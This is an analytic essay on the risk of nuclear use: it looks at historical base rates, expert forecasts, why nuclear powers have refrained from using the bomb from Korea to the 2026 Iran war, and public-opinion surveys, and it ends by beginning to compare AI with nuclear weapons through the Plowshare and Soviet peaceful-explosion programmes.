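A rule devised by the 18th-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a single estimate. It assumes that every possible annual risk from 0 to 100 per cent was equally likely before the count began. The estimate is the number of years with nuclear use plus one, divided by the total number of years plus two. With no use in 81 years, that is 1/83, or 1.2 per cent a year. The result depends heavily on choices that the data cannot settle. Including 1945 as a year with use doubles the estimate to 2.4 per cent. Another standard starting assumption, which gives more weight to risks near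 zero, halves the original estimate to 0.6 per cent.

A bigger problem is that the risk has surely not been constant. In 1947 only the United States had nuclear weapons, and it had very few. The danger was far greater in October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, than in October 1995. Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Soviet Union would go to war over Cuba at between one in three and even. Suppose the true chance of nuclear use was one in three in 1962 and 0.1 per cent in each of the other 80 years. The average would be about 0.5 per cent a year, but no single year's risk was close to that. The chance of nuclear use over the next 50 years would be about 5 per cent without another crisis like Cuba, and about 37 per cent with one. The forecast therefore depends heavily on how often such crises happen, which is hard to estimate from one example in 81 years.

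The years are not independent either, and a past average is a poor guide if the conditions behind it have changed. Washington and Moscow set up a direct communications line in 1963 because messages had taken hours during the Cuban missile crisis, and NORAD barred its staff from connecting test computers to the live system unless they warned everyone first. These changes should have lowered the risk. China's build-up and the loss of the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals have probably raised it.

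### Survivorship bias

The record may also make the past look safer than it was, because only survivors can look back at it, and a large nuclear war would leave fewer of them.

Imagine two equally likely histories, each starting with 100 people. In one, there is no nuclear war and all 100 are alive today. In the other, a nuclear war kills 60 and leaves 40. Of the 140 people alive to ask whether a nuclear war happened, 100, or 71 per cent, would find that it had not, even though the chance of war was 50 per cent.

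The size of this bias depends on how many people the war kills. If it kills 1 per cent of humanity, 100 out of 199 living people see no war, which is very close to the true 50 per cent. The smallest war in the 2022 famine model kills about 4 per cent of people, which raises the share who see no war to 51 per cent. The largest kills about 85 per cent, which raises it to 87 per cent. If a war killed everyone, all living observers would see a peaceful past however high the risk had been, so they could learn nothing about the risk from the fact that humanity still exists.

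A peaceful record is still evidence of low risk for any catastrophe short of extinction, but survivorship bias weakens it. Suppose a war that would kill 60 per cent of people had a 50 per cent chance of happening in one world and a 5 per cent chance in another. Ignoring the bias, a peaceful past is 1.9 times as likely in the safer world. If we instead count survivors across both outcomes, 71 per cent in the riskier world and 98 per cent in the safer one see a peaceful past, so it is only about 1.4 times as likely in the safer world. Philosophers disagree about whether to count survivors this way, since a person is not picked at random from several possible histories.

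The absence of small nuclear attacks is evidence that avoids most of this difficulty. One bomb on an air base or a fleet would leave nearly everyone alive to remember it, and no such attack has happened since 1945. If large nuclear wars would usually start with a small attack, the lack of small attacks is fairly good evidence that large wars were unlikely too. But a false alarm could be an exception, because a government that believed hundreds of missiles were coming might launch hundreds of its own.

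### What forecasters expect

Since the record leaves so much open, researchers have also asked people for estimates. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) conducted the largest survey of nuclear experts, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, for the Forecasting Research Institute. They asked 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than ten million people within a five-year period before 2045. The median expert said 5 per cent and the median superforecaster 1 per cent. Members of the public said 10 per cent.

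Williams and colleagues also collected earlier surveys. The yearly figures for 2024 below come from spreading each forecast evenly over about 21 years.

| Year | Respondents | Event | Median forecast | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 11 nuclear experts | Use in combat by 2047 | 29% | 0.68% |
| 2005 | 79 security experts | Nuclear attack within ten years | 20% | 2.2% |
| 2022 | 12 experts | Nuclear weapons reduce world population by a tenth by 2030 | 1% | 0.11% |
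| 2022 | 88 superforecasters | The same | 0.5% | 0.06% |
| 2024 | 110 experts | More than ten million deaths by 2045 | 5% | 0.25% |
| 2024 | 41 superforecasters | The same | 1% | 0.05% |

These surveys asked about different events, so the numbers are not evidence that experts have become less worried. The numbers fit the historical record reasonably well. If the yearly chance of any nuclear use is 1.2 per cent, as Laplace's rule gives, and about one use in five grows into a war that kills more than ten million people, the yearly chance of such a war is close to the experts' 0.25 per cent. The superforecasters' figure fits the record just as well, because at either rate a long period without such a war was very likely.

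The respondents thought the risk depended on events. The median participant said that violent conflict between Russia and NATO would triple it. Experts gave a Chinese invasion of Taiwan a 25 per cent chance by 2030 and thought it would roughly double the risk. An accidental nuclear explosion did not change the median forecast, which suggests that most respondents expected governments to recognise that it was an accident.

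There are good reasons not to rely heavily on any of these numbers. Most of the evidence that some people can forecast world events well comes from questions about the next one to six months, not the next 20 years. Even over a month, skilled forecasters can disagree widely about nuclear war. In March 2022, eight of them estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month, and their answers ranged from one in 5,000 to one in 20 billion (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

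The experts agreed more about what would help. They most favoured a secure communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states, which the median expert thought would cut the risk by 25 per cent. Their second choice was "failsafe reviews", in which each state looks for ways its own weapons could go off or be launched by mistake. The median expert expected these to cut the risk by 20 per cent, but gave each of the two measures only a 15 per cent chance of being adopted.

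## Wars, surveys and statistics that test the explanations

Fear of nuclear retaliation should matter least when a nuclear power fights a country without nuclear weapons, so these wars are the best place to look for other restraints. In the five wars below, the most consistent reason for not using nuclear weapons is their low military value, and there is good evidence of a norm against using them in the American cases. Survey experiments suggest that ordinary people would accept nuclear use more readily than the word "taboo" implies. Statistics cannot yet show whether the bomb prevented a third world war, and whether it has done more good than harm so far depends on the answer.

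### Opponents without the bomb

A country without nuclear weapons may have an ally that has them, so deterrence can play a part even in a war where only one side is nuclear-armed.

| War | Nuclear power fighting | Opponent's nuclear-armed backers | Best evidence about motives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, 1950–53 | United States | Soviet Union | Records of secret meetings |
| Vietnam, 1965–73 | United States | Soviet Union, China | Memos, tapes, memoirs |
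| Gulf War, 1991 | United States, Britain, France | None | Memoirs |
| Ukraine, from 2022 | Russia | United States, Britain, France | Public statements, reported intelligence |
| Iran, from 2026 | United States, Israel | None committed to its defence | Public statements |

The Gulf War and the war on Iran are the only cases in which leaders could come close to ignoring the risk of nuclear retaliation. The evidence about motives is best for the oldest wars, but those are also the wars in which deterrence is hardest to rule out as an explanation.

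### Korea and Vietnam

When the Korean War began in June 1950, the United States had about 300 atomic bombs and the Soviet Union perhaps five. China entered the war that autumn and drove the Americans back. On 30 November Truman told reporters that the use of the bomb had always been under "active consideration", and the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington in alarm. In April 1951 Truman let the air force take nine bombs to the western Pacific in case China or the Soviet Union widened the war, but the bombs never went on to Korea.

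In a memo in November 1950, Paul Nitze, the State Department's chief planner, set out the objections to using atomic bombs in the Korean War. He wrote that Chinese troops seldom gathered in groups large enough to justify an atomic bomb, and that bombing Manchurian cities would kill many civilians, turn Asian opinion against the United States and probably bring the Soviet Union into the war. A year later American forces practised atomic attacks over North Korea with dummy bombs and found that they could rarely locate large groups of troops in time.

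Nitze's memo therefore supports deterrence, the norm and the argument from poor military value. By 1953 the military objection was weaker, because the United States had more than a thousand bombs, including smaller ones for the battlefield. That makes Dulles's private complaint that world opinion ruled out the bomb stronger evidence for the norm, because this restraint remained after better weapons had removed some of the others.

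American planning for the use of nuclear weapons in Vietnam went furthest in early 1968, when North Vietnamese troops surrounded an American base at Khe Sanh. General William Westmoreland, the American commander, approved a secret plan called Fracture Jaw to move nuclear weapons to South Vietnam in case he needed them. When President Johnson found out, he was furious and stopped it. Tom Johnson, an aide who took notes at the meetings, later said the president feared a wider war that China would join, as it had in Korea. Westmoreland thought it was a mistake to rule out nuclear weapons.

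President Nixon considered a sharp escalation in 1969. In his memoirs he wrote that using tactical nuclear weapons, or bombing the dykes that protected North Vietnam's farmland, would have caused an uproar at home and abroad. Large protests that October helped persuade him to drop his plans for escalation. The physicists' study of 1967 had found that tactical nuclear weapons would do little good against guerrillas. Nixon's reasons fit the norm, but only as pressure from other people. Johnson's are closer to ordinary deterrence, because China had tested its first bomb in 1964.

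### The Gulf War

By 1991 the Soviet Union supported the United Nations' demands on Iraq, and nobody was going to retaliate with nuclear weapons on Iraq's behalf. Iraq did have chemical weapons, which it had used against Iran in the 1980s. In January, James Baker, the American secretary of state, warned Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, that the United States would take vengeance if Iraq used them again. Baker left the threat vague on purpose. In his 1995 memoir, *The Politics of Diplomacy*, he wrote that President Bush had decided in December not to retaliate with nuclear or chemical weapons, even after a chemical attack.

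Deterrence cannot explain Bush's decision to rule out nuclear retaliation against Iraq. Colin Powell's study of nuclear strikes on an armoured division partly explains it, since Powell wrote that the study removed any doubts he still had about how impractical the weapons were. But the study concerned troops spread over a desert, and Bush also ruled out nuclear retaliation against Iraq's airfields, bunkers and capital city before he knew how the war would go. The norm against using nuclear weapons explains that better. The Americans also had little to gain from using the bomb, because they expected to win without it and did so after a ground campaign of 100 hours.

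Iraq fired about 40 missiles at Israel, which had nuclear weapons and did not retaliate at all. Like the leaders of China in 1950 and Argentina in 1982, Iraq's leaders attacked a nuclear power and apparently did not expect a nuclear reply, at least if they used conventional warheads.

### Ukraine

Russia has come closer than the United States did in 1991 to a situation where using nuclear weapons might look worthwhile. On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, President Putin warned that anyone who interfered would face consequences they had never seen. In September and October, Ukrainian forces drove the Russians back in the north-east and threatened to trap about 30,000 Russian troops near the southern city of Kherson. According to Bob Woodward's *War* (2024), American intelligence estimated a 50 per cent chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if those troops were about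 to be destroyed.

American officials warned of "catastrophic consequences", which many people assumed meant a conventional attack on Russian forces. India's prime minister told Putin that this was no time for war, and in November President Xi publicly opposed any use or threat of nuclear weapons. William Burns, then director of the CIA, thought the Indian and Chinese warnings had an effect. Putin said on 27 October that a nuclear strike on Ukraine would make no political or military sense. Two weeks later the Russians withdrew across the Dnipro in good order, so the disaster American intelligence had worried about never happened.

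All of this fits several explanations. Putin's stated reason was military and political. The American threat to attack was a form of deterrence, although the attack would have been conventional. China and India were enforcing something like the norm, and both mattered to Russia because they bought its oil. In the deterrence formula, they raised C, the losses Russia would suffer even if nobody retaliated. No Russian records exist to show which of these Putin cared about, or whether he ever seriously considered using the bomb.

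Events since then show that some of Russia's warnings were exaggerated. Ukrainian troops invaded the Russian region of Kursk in August 2024 and held part of it for months, and Ukraine has since struck Russia's nuclear-capable bombers on the ground. Russia loosened its conditions for nuclear use in November 2024, but it responded to both attacks with conventional weapons. NATO countries have armed Ukraine without sending their own troops into combat, in large part because they fear Russia's nuclear arsenal. Deterrence has therefore probably worked for Russia, even though its nuclear weapons have not won the war.

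### Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day. Iran has no nuclear weapons, and its 2025 treaty with Russia contains no promise of defence. On 31 August, a day after American and Iranian forces exchanged strikes, a reporter asked President Trump whether he had ruled out nuclear weapons. He replied, "Well, I would never say that, but the answer is yes," according to *Iran War Day 186* (Nicastro, 2026). He said he saw no reason to use them on a country that was "totally defeated militarily".

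Trump gave the same kind of reason twice more. Political Wire's *Trump Rules Out Nuclear Weapons, Ground Troops in Iran* (2026) quotes him as saying in mid-October, "I wouldn't use nuclear. We don't have to." On 3 November he told Politico, "I don't need it." Each time he spoke about need, which fits the argument that the bomb has few military uses. He didn't mention morality or fear of retaliation in any of the three answers.

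Nuclear weapons are still better than conventional ones at a few jobs, including destroying deeply buried bunkers, which complicates that argument. One example is Pickaxe Mountain, an underground site in Iran just over a mile from Natanz, the country's main enrichment plant. Some estimates put the site's core 100 metres down in granite. In June 2025 American bombers dropped 14 GBU-57s, their largest conventional bombs, on Natanz and another site, but did not strike Pickaxe Mountain. *What a US nuclear strike on Iran’s Pickaxe Mountain could look like* (Cook, 2026) reports that even those bombs would struggle to destroy it.

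On 1 November the broadcaster Tucker Carlson claimed that the US government might be within days of a nuclear strike on Iran, under pressure from Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. Carlson gave no evidence, and the White House said he had no insight into its plans. *Trump threatens to give Iran "the hammer" as Carlson alleges nuclear plot* (Cole, 2026) reports that his post had more than 48 million views by the next day. Speculation had begun earlier, and an Iranian-American group was already asking Congress for answers in mid-October.

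Cook's experts thought a strike very unlikely but described how it might work. William Alberque, a former head of NATO's centre on nuclear non-proliferation, suggested that several GBU-57s could open a path into the mountain for a small nuclear bomb, which would limit the fallout. Even that would probably not end Iran's programme or destroy its enriched uranium. By mid-2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, containing about 264 kilograms of uranium-235. By the IAEA's measure, that is enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Nobody outside Iran can be sure how much of it, if any, is under the mountain.

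*How Iran is preparing to deal with nuclear fallout* (O'Connor, 2026) cites a 2005 National Academies estimate that a nuclear strike on a remote target could kill hundreds to hundreds of thousands of people, depending on the yield and the wind. A Tehran-based analyst told O'Connor that Iran would respond by testing its own bomb. Alberque expected a strike to destroy the Non-Proliferation Treaty and make South Korea, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and perhaps Japan reconsider their need for nuclear weapons. So the likely gain was small even at the target best suited to the bomb, and the wider harm was enormous.

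The public reaction is some evidence for the norm. Kyrylenko (2026) reports in *Coalition Urges Congress to Stop Trump From Nuking Iran*, an article in a right-wing magazine, that more than 200 organisations asked Congress to prevent a nuclear attack. The left-wing site Common Dreams, in *To Avoid 'Unconscionable Horror,' Trump Called to 'Unequivocally Rule Out' Nuclear Attack* (2026), also found opposition across the political spectrum. Trump called the original question "stupid", which may mean that he finds the idea absurd for reasons beyond military need, or equally that he was annoyed with the reporter.

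By early December the war had settled into a stalemate, with an American blockade of Iran's ports. Trump said on 1 December that the United States no longer needed an agreement, while Iranian officials promised to break the blockade, according to Ya Libnan's *Live Updates* (2026). In late November, American officials were reportedly debating a conventional escalation, an attempt to kill top Iranian leaders (NBC, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Officials Debating Targeting Iran’s Leaders* (2026)). Trump has since said that new Israeli strikes would "make sense", according to CBS News' *Live Updates*. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon, but the war is not over, and Trump's reason for restraint would weaken if he started to lose.

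### How firm the norm is

Wars rarely show what leaders would have done if the bomb had been more useful. Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) put that question to about 760 American adults in *Atomic Aversion*. Respondents were asked to imagine that al-Qaeda had a nuclear weapons laboratory in Syria, which the United States could attack with either conventional or nuclear missiles. Either attack would kill about 1,000 Syrian civilians. The researchers varied only how likely the conventional attack was to succeed.

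When both attacks had a 90 per cent chance of success, about 19 per cent of people preferred the nuclear one. People who saw no difference between the weapons should have split roughly evenly, so this is evidence of an aversion to nuclear weapons. But the share rose to about 39 per cent when the conventional attack's chance of success fell to 70 per cent, and to about 51 per cent when it fell to 45 per cent. If the president had already gone ahead with the nuclear attack, nearly half would have approved even when it had no advantage, and more than three quarters when its advantage was greatest.

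*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) reports a 2015 survey of 780 Americans about a much more destructive attack. In the scenario, Iran sinks an American ship and kills 2,403 people, the number who died at Pearl Harbor. The United States invades but gets stuck after losing 10,000 troops. The president can either push on to Tehran, losing another 20,000 American lives, or bomb Mashhad, Iran's second-largest city, to shock the government into surrender.

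| Attack on Mashhad | Iranian civilians killed | Share preferring it to the ground war |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 100,000 | 56% |
| Nuclear | 2 million | 48% |
| Conventional | 100,000 | 67% |

Each version went to a separate group of perhaps 150 to 200 people, so each percentage has a margin of error of 7 or 8 points, and the drop from 56 to 48 per cent could be chance. About 60 per cent said they would approve of the nuclear attack if the president ordered it, whether the attack killed 100,000 people or 2 million. The preference for conventional bombing suggests that some people object to nuclear weapons in particular. But most respondents were willing to kill a great many foreign civilians to save American troops, although the nuclear taboo and the laws of war both forbid this.

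The same research also found evidence that attitudes had changed. In a 1945 poll, almost 23 per cent of Americans wished their country had dropped many more atomic bombs before Japan had a chance to surrender. When Sagan and Valentino repeated the question in 2015, only about 3 per cent gave that answer. People may still make an exception to today's standards in a future war, even if they apply them to a past one.

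The answers also depend partly on what people have in mind when they choose. In *Still Taboo?*, Koch and Wells (2021) found less support for nuclear use among people who had read more about what the weapons do. In *The Stopping Power of Norms*, Carpenter and Montgomery (2020) repeated the conventional version of the Iran survey and found that people were less willing to bomb the city if they were first asked about the laws of war. Officials who advise a president would hear arguments about both the weapons' effects and the law, so the original surveys may overstate how many informed people would agree to an attack.

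Dill, Sagan and Valentino (2022) found in *Kettles of Hawks* that many people in Britain, France and Israel, like many Americans, would support a nuclear strike that offered a clear military advantage. Russians seem more reluctant. When Smetana and Onderco (2023) asked them about a losing war with NATO for *From Moscow with a Mushroom Cloud?*, most disapproved of using nuclear weapons. But that scenario carried an obvious risk of retaliation, while a strike on a terrorist laboratory in Syria did not, so the difference may have little to do with morality.

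One objection to all these surveys is that leaders, not the public, decide on nuclear strikes. Respondents also know that nobody will die because of their answers. The political scientist Reid Pauly looked for better evidence in war games that the Pentagon ran for senior officials and experts during the Cold War. His study, *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), found that the players were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even against opponents that had none. Pauly told Cook in November that using a nuclear weapon on Iran would be "catastrophically stupid".

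But the objection does not save every version of the norm. Tannenwald gives public opinion a large role in restraining Eisenhower and Nixon. If voters would now approve of a strike that saved American lives, a president has less to fear from them, and restraint depends more on allies, advisers and the president's conscience. In May, Slovic and McDermott (2026) warned in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* that Trump's psychology made nuclear use in Iran more likely. Slovic had earlier helped to repeat the Mashhad survey.

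Trump said in October that he did not expect to send ground troops to Iran, so the real war has not yet forced a president to make the choice in that survey, between a nuclear strike and 20,000 American deaths. The norm against using nuclear weapons probably restrains leaders when the bomb offers a modest advantage, but nobody knows whether it would if the advantage were large.

### Did the bomb prevent wars?

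Deterrence theorists also credit nuclear weapons with preventing wars, above all a third world war. Rauchhaus tested this claim in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (2009) by comparing pairs of countries, year by year, from the late nineteenth century to 2000. His statistical model accounted for distance, alliances, trade, democracy and military strength.

Rauchhaus found that two countries were much less likely to fight a war if both had nuclear weapons, but more likely to have smaller clashes, as the stability-instability paradox predicts. If only one had the bomb, war was more likely than if neither did. The results seemed to support Waltz's view that nuclear weapons make war between their owners almost impossible, but also to suggest that uneven possession is dangerous.

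In *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, Bell and Miller (2015) reanalysed the data and pointed out that Rauchhaus's figures implied a war between two nuclear powers was 2.7 million times less likely than one between two countries without the bomb. An effect of that size is not believable, and it came from a known weakness of the method. If one group has no wars, the model can always fit the data a little better by lowering the estimated risk, and it stops at an arbitrary number close to zero.

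Using a method designed for very rare events, Bell and Miller found no significant difference between pairs of nuclear powers and other pairs of countries in their risk of war or smaller clashes. Pairs with one nuclear power had more low-level conflict but not more wars. Bell and Miller thought this was because countries that get the bomb take on wider interests, which give them more to quarrel about. There may be too few cases to detect an effect of the bomb, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't rule one out.

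By a rough count, all the possible pairs of nuclear powers add up to only about 770 pair-years between 1949 and 2000, counting each country from its first test and Israel from 1967. If such a pair would fight on average once in 1,000 years without the bomb, the chance of no war in that period is 46 per cent, so the peace needs no explanation. If it would fight once in 100 years, the chance is about 0.04 per cent, and something must have prevented wars. The conclusion therefore depends on how often these countries would have fought without the bomb, which nobody can observe.

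Most of the pairs also provide very little evidence. Britain and France would not have fought each other after 1945 even without nuclear weapons, and neither would Israel and France. The useful evidence comes from a handful of real rivals, such as the United States and the Soviet Union, or India and Pakistan. Even among these, the Kargil fighting of 1999 might not count as a war, because researchers usually set the minimum at 1,000 battle deaths and the toll was close to that. Countries with dangerous enemies are also more likely to build the bomb, which can make it look as if the bomb causes conflict.

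### Is the long peace unusual?

In 1986 the historian John Lewis Gaddis called the absence of war between the superpowers the "long peace". If it could easily have happened by chance, there would be less reason to credit nuclear weapons for it. Whether chance is a plausible explanation depends on which wars one counts.

There were two world wars between 1815 and 1945, or one every 65 years. At that rate, the chance of avoiding a third in the 81 years since is about 28 per cent, so its absence is unremarkable. But if smaller wars such as the Franco-Prussian War of 1870 are included, great powers fought each other about seven times between 1815 and 1945. American and Chinese troops fought in Korea until 1953, and no two great powers have fought a full-scale war since. At the rate of seven wars in 130 years, the chance of going 73 years without one is about 2 per cent.

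The second calculation, which makes the peace look special, assumes that the risk of war was constant before 1945. No two European great powers fought each other in the 43 years between 1871 and the outbreak of the First World War in 1914. Starting in 1945 also exaggerates the contrast, because the peace began just after the deadliest war in history and people noticed it only once it had become long.

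*Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (Clauset, 2018) analyses 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, which avoids having to choose a list of great powers. In this data, wars ten times as deadly are only about a third as common. If that pattern holds, a few enormous wars cause most of the deaths, and long gaps between them are normal. Clauset concluded that the postwar peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it could be statistically distinguished from chance.

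Cunen, Hjort and Nygård (2020) were more hopeful in *Statistical Sightings of Better Angels*. They allowed the pattern of war deaths to change at an unknown date and found signs that wars became less deadly, most likely from 1950. That is only a year after the first Soviet nuclear test and well before both superpowers had secure second-strike forces, so it fits mutual deterrence only loosely. The date is also uncertain, and the wars in the data are mostly between countries that had no nuclear weapons. Mueller would also expect a decline, because he thinks rich countries were turning against war anyway.

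The statistics are therefore compatible with both views. The long peace does not prove that nuclear deterrence works, and deterrence could still work even though significance tests do not detect the long peace.

### Lives saved and lives lost

Whether the bomb has so far done more harm than good depends on the contested question of whether it prevented a large war. If it didn't, its effects have been the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the victims of weapons tests and factories, trillions of dollars in spending and a continuing risk of catastrophe. It would then clearly have done more harm than good, unless the 1945 bombings saved more lives by ending the war sooner, which historians still dispute. If it prevented even one war on the scale of the Second World War, it saved about 75 million lives.

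The bomb's toll so far is about 1.2 million deaths. Deterrence would have offset them if it had lowered the chance of a war that killed 75 million people by 1.6 percentage points over the whole 81 years, because 1.6 per cent of 75 million is 1.2 million. Many people who doubt that deterrence kept the peace would still accept that it reduced the risk by that much.

But this counts only the deaths that happened, and getting through the period without a nuclear war doesn't show that the risk was worth taking. Suppose the yearly chance of a nuclear war was 0.25 per cent, the median expert forecast for one that kills more than ten million people, and that such a war would kill 100 million. Over 81 years the chance comes to about 18 per cent, or 18 million expected deaths. To be worth that risk, the bomb would have had to lower the chance of a world war by about 26 percentage points. With the superforecasters'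 figure of 0.05 per cent a year, the required reduction would be about 7 points.

This calculation applies forecasts for the next two decades to the past, and the risk during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 alone may have been higher than either forecast. It also leaves out smaller wars. Deterrence may have pushed the superpowers' rivalry into places like Korea and Vietnam, where millions died, although the superpowers might have fought there anyway. It is reasonable to think that the bomb has saved lives so far, but that building it was still a terrible gamble.

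### What would settle these disputes

The most useful evidence about the wars would be the private records of governments other than the American one. Russia's files for autumn 2022, if Moscow ever opens them, might contain a military study that found no worthwhile targets, a warning from Beijing that alarmed Putin, or nothing, because nobody seriously proposed a strike. American files on Pickaxe Mountain could show whether planners offered Trump a nuclear option and, if so, why he turned it down. Historians may have to wait decades for these records, as they did for those of Eisenhower's secret meetings in 1953.

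More surveys of the public would reveal little about how strong the norm is in government. Researchers would learn more from war games with serving officials, especially in Russia, China, India and Pakistan, in which using nuclear weapons offers a large and certain advantage. Tannenwald's account would be much stronger if officials still refused to use them and gave moral reasons in private. If they agreed as soon as the risk of retaliation disappeared, the norm would look like little more than caution. The world's reaction to a real nuclear attack would be better evidence than any game, though nobody should want to get it that way.

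More years of peace would add to the evidence on the long peace only slowly, and they would not reveal its cause. Evidence about individual crises could tell us more. The strongest evidence that the bomb deters would be a record showing that a government decided to attack another great power with conventional forces, then called off the attack because it feared a nuclear reply. Such a record is most likely to come from the confrontations over Berlin in 1961 or on the Soviet-Chinese border in 1969. In 1969 Soviet officials sounded out the Americans about a strike on China's nuclear sites, but the strike never came. China had at most a few dozen warheads, so if Soviet records showed that fear of them prevented the strike, that would be the best evidence yet for Waltz's claim that even a small arsenal deters.

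## How AI differs from nuclear weapons as a technology

Nuclear weapons change the physical world mainly when they explode. A government that wants warheads for deterrence can keep them for decades, never fire one and still think they were worth the money. This non-use helps explain why the bomb has left most people's lives much as they were. Artificial intelligence (AI) has its effects through daily use, which the companies that make it try to increase, since a company that spent billions of dollars on an AI system and never let anyone run it would have wasted the money.

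Most current AI systems are built around a model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text and other data. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which store what the model has learned. People use models to answer questions, write software or translate documents. Models also increasingly work as agents, carrying out long series of steps on a computer with little supervision.

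AI is often compared to nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons. These works describe similarities in the scale of possible harm, the mix of civilian and military uses, and the rivalry between great powers, but they also list many differences. Hatz still thinks the comparison is useful, partly because a difference can show in advance that a nuclear policy will not work for AI.

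| Feature | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Source of most effects | An explosion, or the threat of one | Everyday use |
| Range of uses | Destruction and deterrence | Most work done on a computer |
| Improvement | Largest yield reached in 1961 | Still fast |
| Scarce input | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips |
| Cost of a second copy | A second load of fissile material | Almost nothing |
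| Owners | Nine states | Mostly companies, plus anyone who downloads a model |
| Behaviour | Inert until something sets it off | Can act in ways its makers did not intend |

### Digging with hydrogen bombs

A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, has uses across most of the economy and keeps improving. The United States and the Soviet Union each spent about two decades looking for everyday uses for nuclear explosions, so there is good evidence about whether the bomb could have become such a technology.

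The US Atomic Energy Commission set up Project Plowshare in 1957 to find peaceful uses for nuclear explosives, and named it after the biblical line about beating swords into ploughshares. Earth-moving seemed the best use, and hydrogen bombs seemed the best tool for it because their fuel was cheap. Edward Teller, the physicist who promoted "clean" bombs, became the project's best-known advocate. In 1959 he told Alaskans that if they had a mountain in the wrong place they should "just drop us a card", according to *“Peaceful” nuclear explosives?* (Pell, 2023).

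The most impressive result was a crater in the Nevada desert that more than 10,000 tourists now visit each year. On 6 July 1962 the commission exploded a 104-kiloton hydrogen bomb 635 feet (194 metres) underground. The blast threw out about 12 million tons of earth and left a crater 1,280 feet (390 metres) wide and 320 feet (98 metres) deep, according to the Nevada National Security Site's *Sedan Crater* (2022). That is about 115 tons of earth for every ton of the bomb's yield in TNT.

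Nobody ever dug anything useful with nuclear explosives in the United States. The first plan was to blast a harbour 823 metres long at Cape Thompson in Alaska with five hydrogen bombs totalling 2.4 megatons. Officials called the area a barren wasteland, but an Inupiat community lived 48 kilometres away at Point Hope and hunted caribou there. Its residents knew what nuclear tests had done at Bikini and organised against the plan. Biologists then confirmed that radioactivity passed from lichens to the caribou that ate them, and then to people. The Atomic Energy Commission abandoned the plan in 1962.

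A much bigger goal was to use nuclear explosives to dig a canal through Central America that would replace the one in Panama. In 1964 Congress approved $17.5 million to study possible routes and methods. The study found that up to 30,000 people might have to leave their homes. The 1963 test ban also prohibited explosions that sent radioactive debris across a border, and it was hard to predict where the debris would go. One Plowshare test in Nevada in 1965 unexpectedly made a crater, and its cloud nearly drifted into Canada. Weapons designers built explosives that would release very little fission debris, but in 1970 the canal commission advised the government not to count on nuclear digging.

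The last use Plowshare pursued was extracting natural gas. Some rock holds gas too tightly for ordinary wells, and a nuclear explosion deep underground can crack it. The commission and several energy companies tried this three times, in New Mexico in 1967 and in Colorado in 1969 and 1973. The 1969 well produced nearly six million cubic metres of gas in a month. But the gas contained tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, and regulators would not let the company sell it. By 1974 the government and its partners had spent about 82 million dollars on the gas work. The Nevada National Security Site (2023) reports an estimate that 25 years of production would have earned back only 15 to 40 per cent of that.

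By then the public was hostile as well. When a company proposed using a nuclear explosion to create a gas storage cavern under a Pennsylvania forest, the local newspaper ran a headline saying the project would "Employ 2 to 4 Men". Opponents collected 4,600 signatures, and the company withdrew. Plowshare carried out 27 tests with 35 explosives between 1961 and 1973, and officially ended a few years later without producing a commercial product.

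The Soviet programme was much larger and achieved more. Nordyke (1998), in *The Soviet Program for Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Explosions*, counts 122 blasts for 13 purposes between 1965 and 1988. The first, in a dry riverbed in Kazakhstan, had a yield of 140 kilotons and made a crater 408 metres wide and 100 metres deep. Spring floods turned the crater into a reservoir, which was still watering cattle in the 1990s. But the blast spread detectable radioactivity as far as Japan, less than two years after Moscow signed the test ban.

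Soviet engineers also planned a canal, to send water from a northern river towards the shrinking Caspian Sea, and proposed using several hundred nuclear explosives to dig 65 kilometres of the route. In a 1971 trial, three 15-kiloton explosives opened a trench 700 metres long, but its wet sides slumped until it was only 10 to 15 metres deep. The government dropped the whole diversion scheme in the 1980s, largely on environmental grounds.

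Explosions deep underground were more successful. Geologists used 39 of them to send shock waves through the Earth's crust and map its structure. Another 25 hollowed out caverns in salt to store a liquid by-product of gas fields, though almost half the caverns at the two main sites failed. Four sealed runaway gas wells that Soviet crews could not close by other means. Others raised output at some oil fields, but radioactivity later appeared in dozens of wells at one field, and local refineries reportedly refused its oil. The programme stopped in 1989, when Mikhail Gorbachev suspended all nuclear testing.

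James Schlesinger, who joined the Atomic Energy Commission in 1971, observed that nuclear explosions could matter to the economy only if they were common, and each site would then be a possible source of radioactivity near somebody's home. Nordyke, who used to work at the American laboratory that led Plowshare, sees this as the basic problem. Russia must monitor more than 100 explosion sites indefinitely. Weapons designers can also learn from any peaceful explosion, and India described its first nuclear test in 1974 as peaceful. China asked for an exemption for peaceful explosions during the test-ban negotiations of the 1990s but gave way in 1996. The treaty will prohibit them if it ever comes into force, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Peaceful Nuclear Explosions*.

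Nuclear physics has had successful civilian uses, but they don't involve explosions. Hospitals treat cancer with radiation, and reactors supply about 9 per cent of the world's electricity. Even in the case of reactors, the general-purpose technology is electricity, which can be generated in several other ways.

### How far AI has spread

More than a billion people, at least one in eight, use AI about four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026) describes AI as "a general-purpose capability" that people already use in biology, computer security and military decisions.

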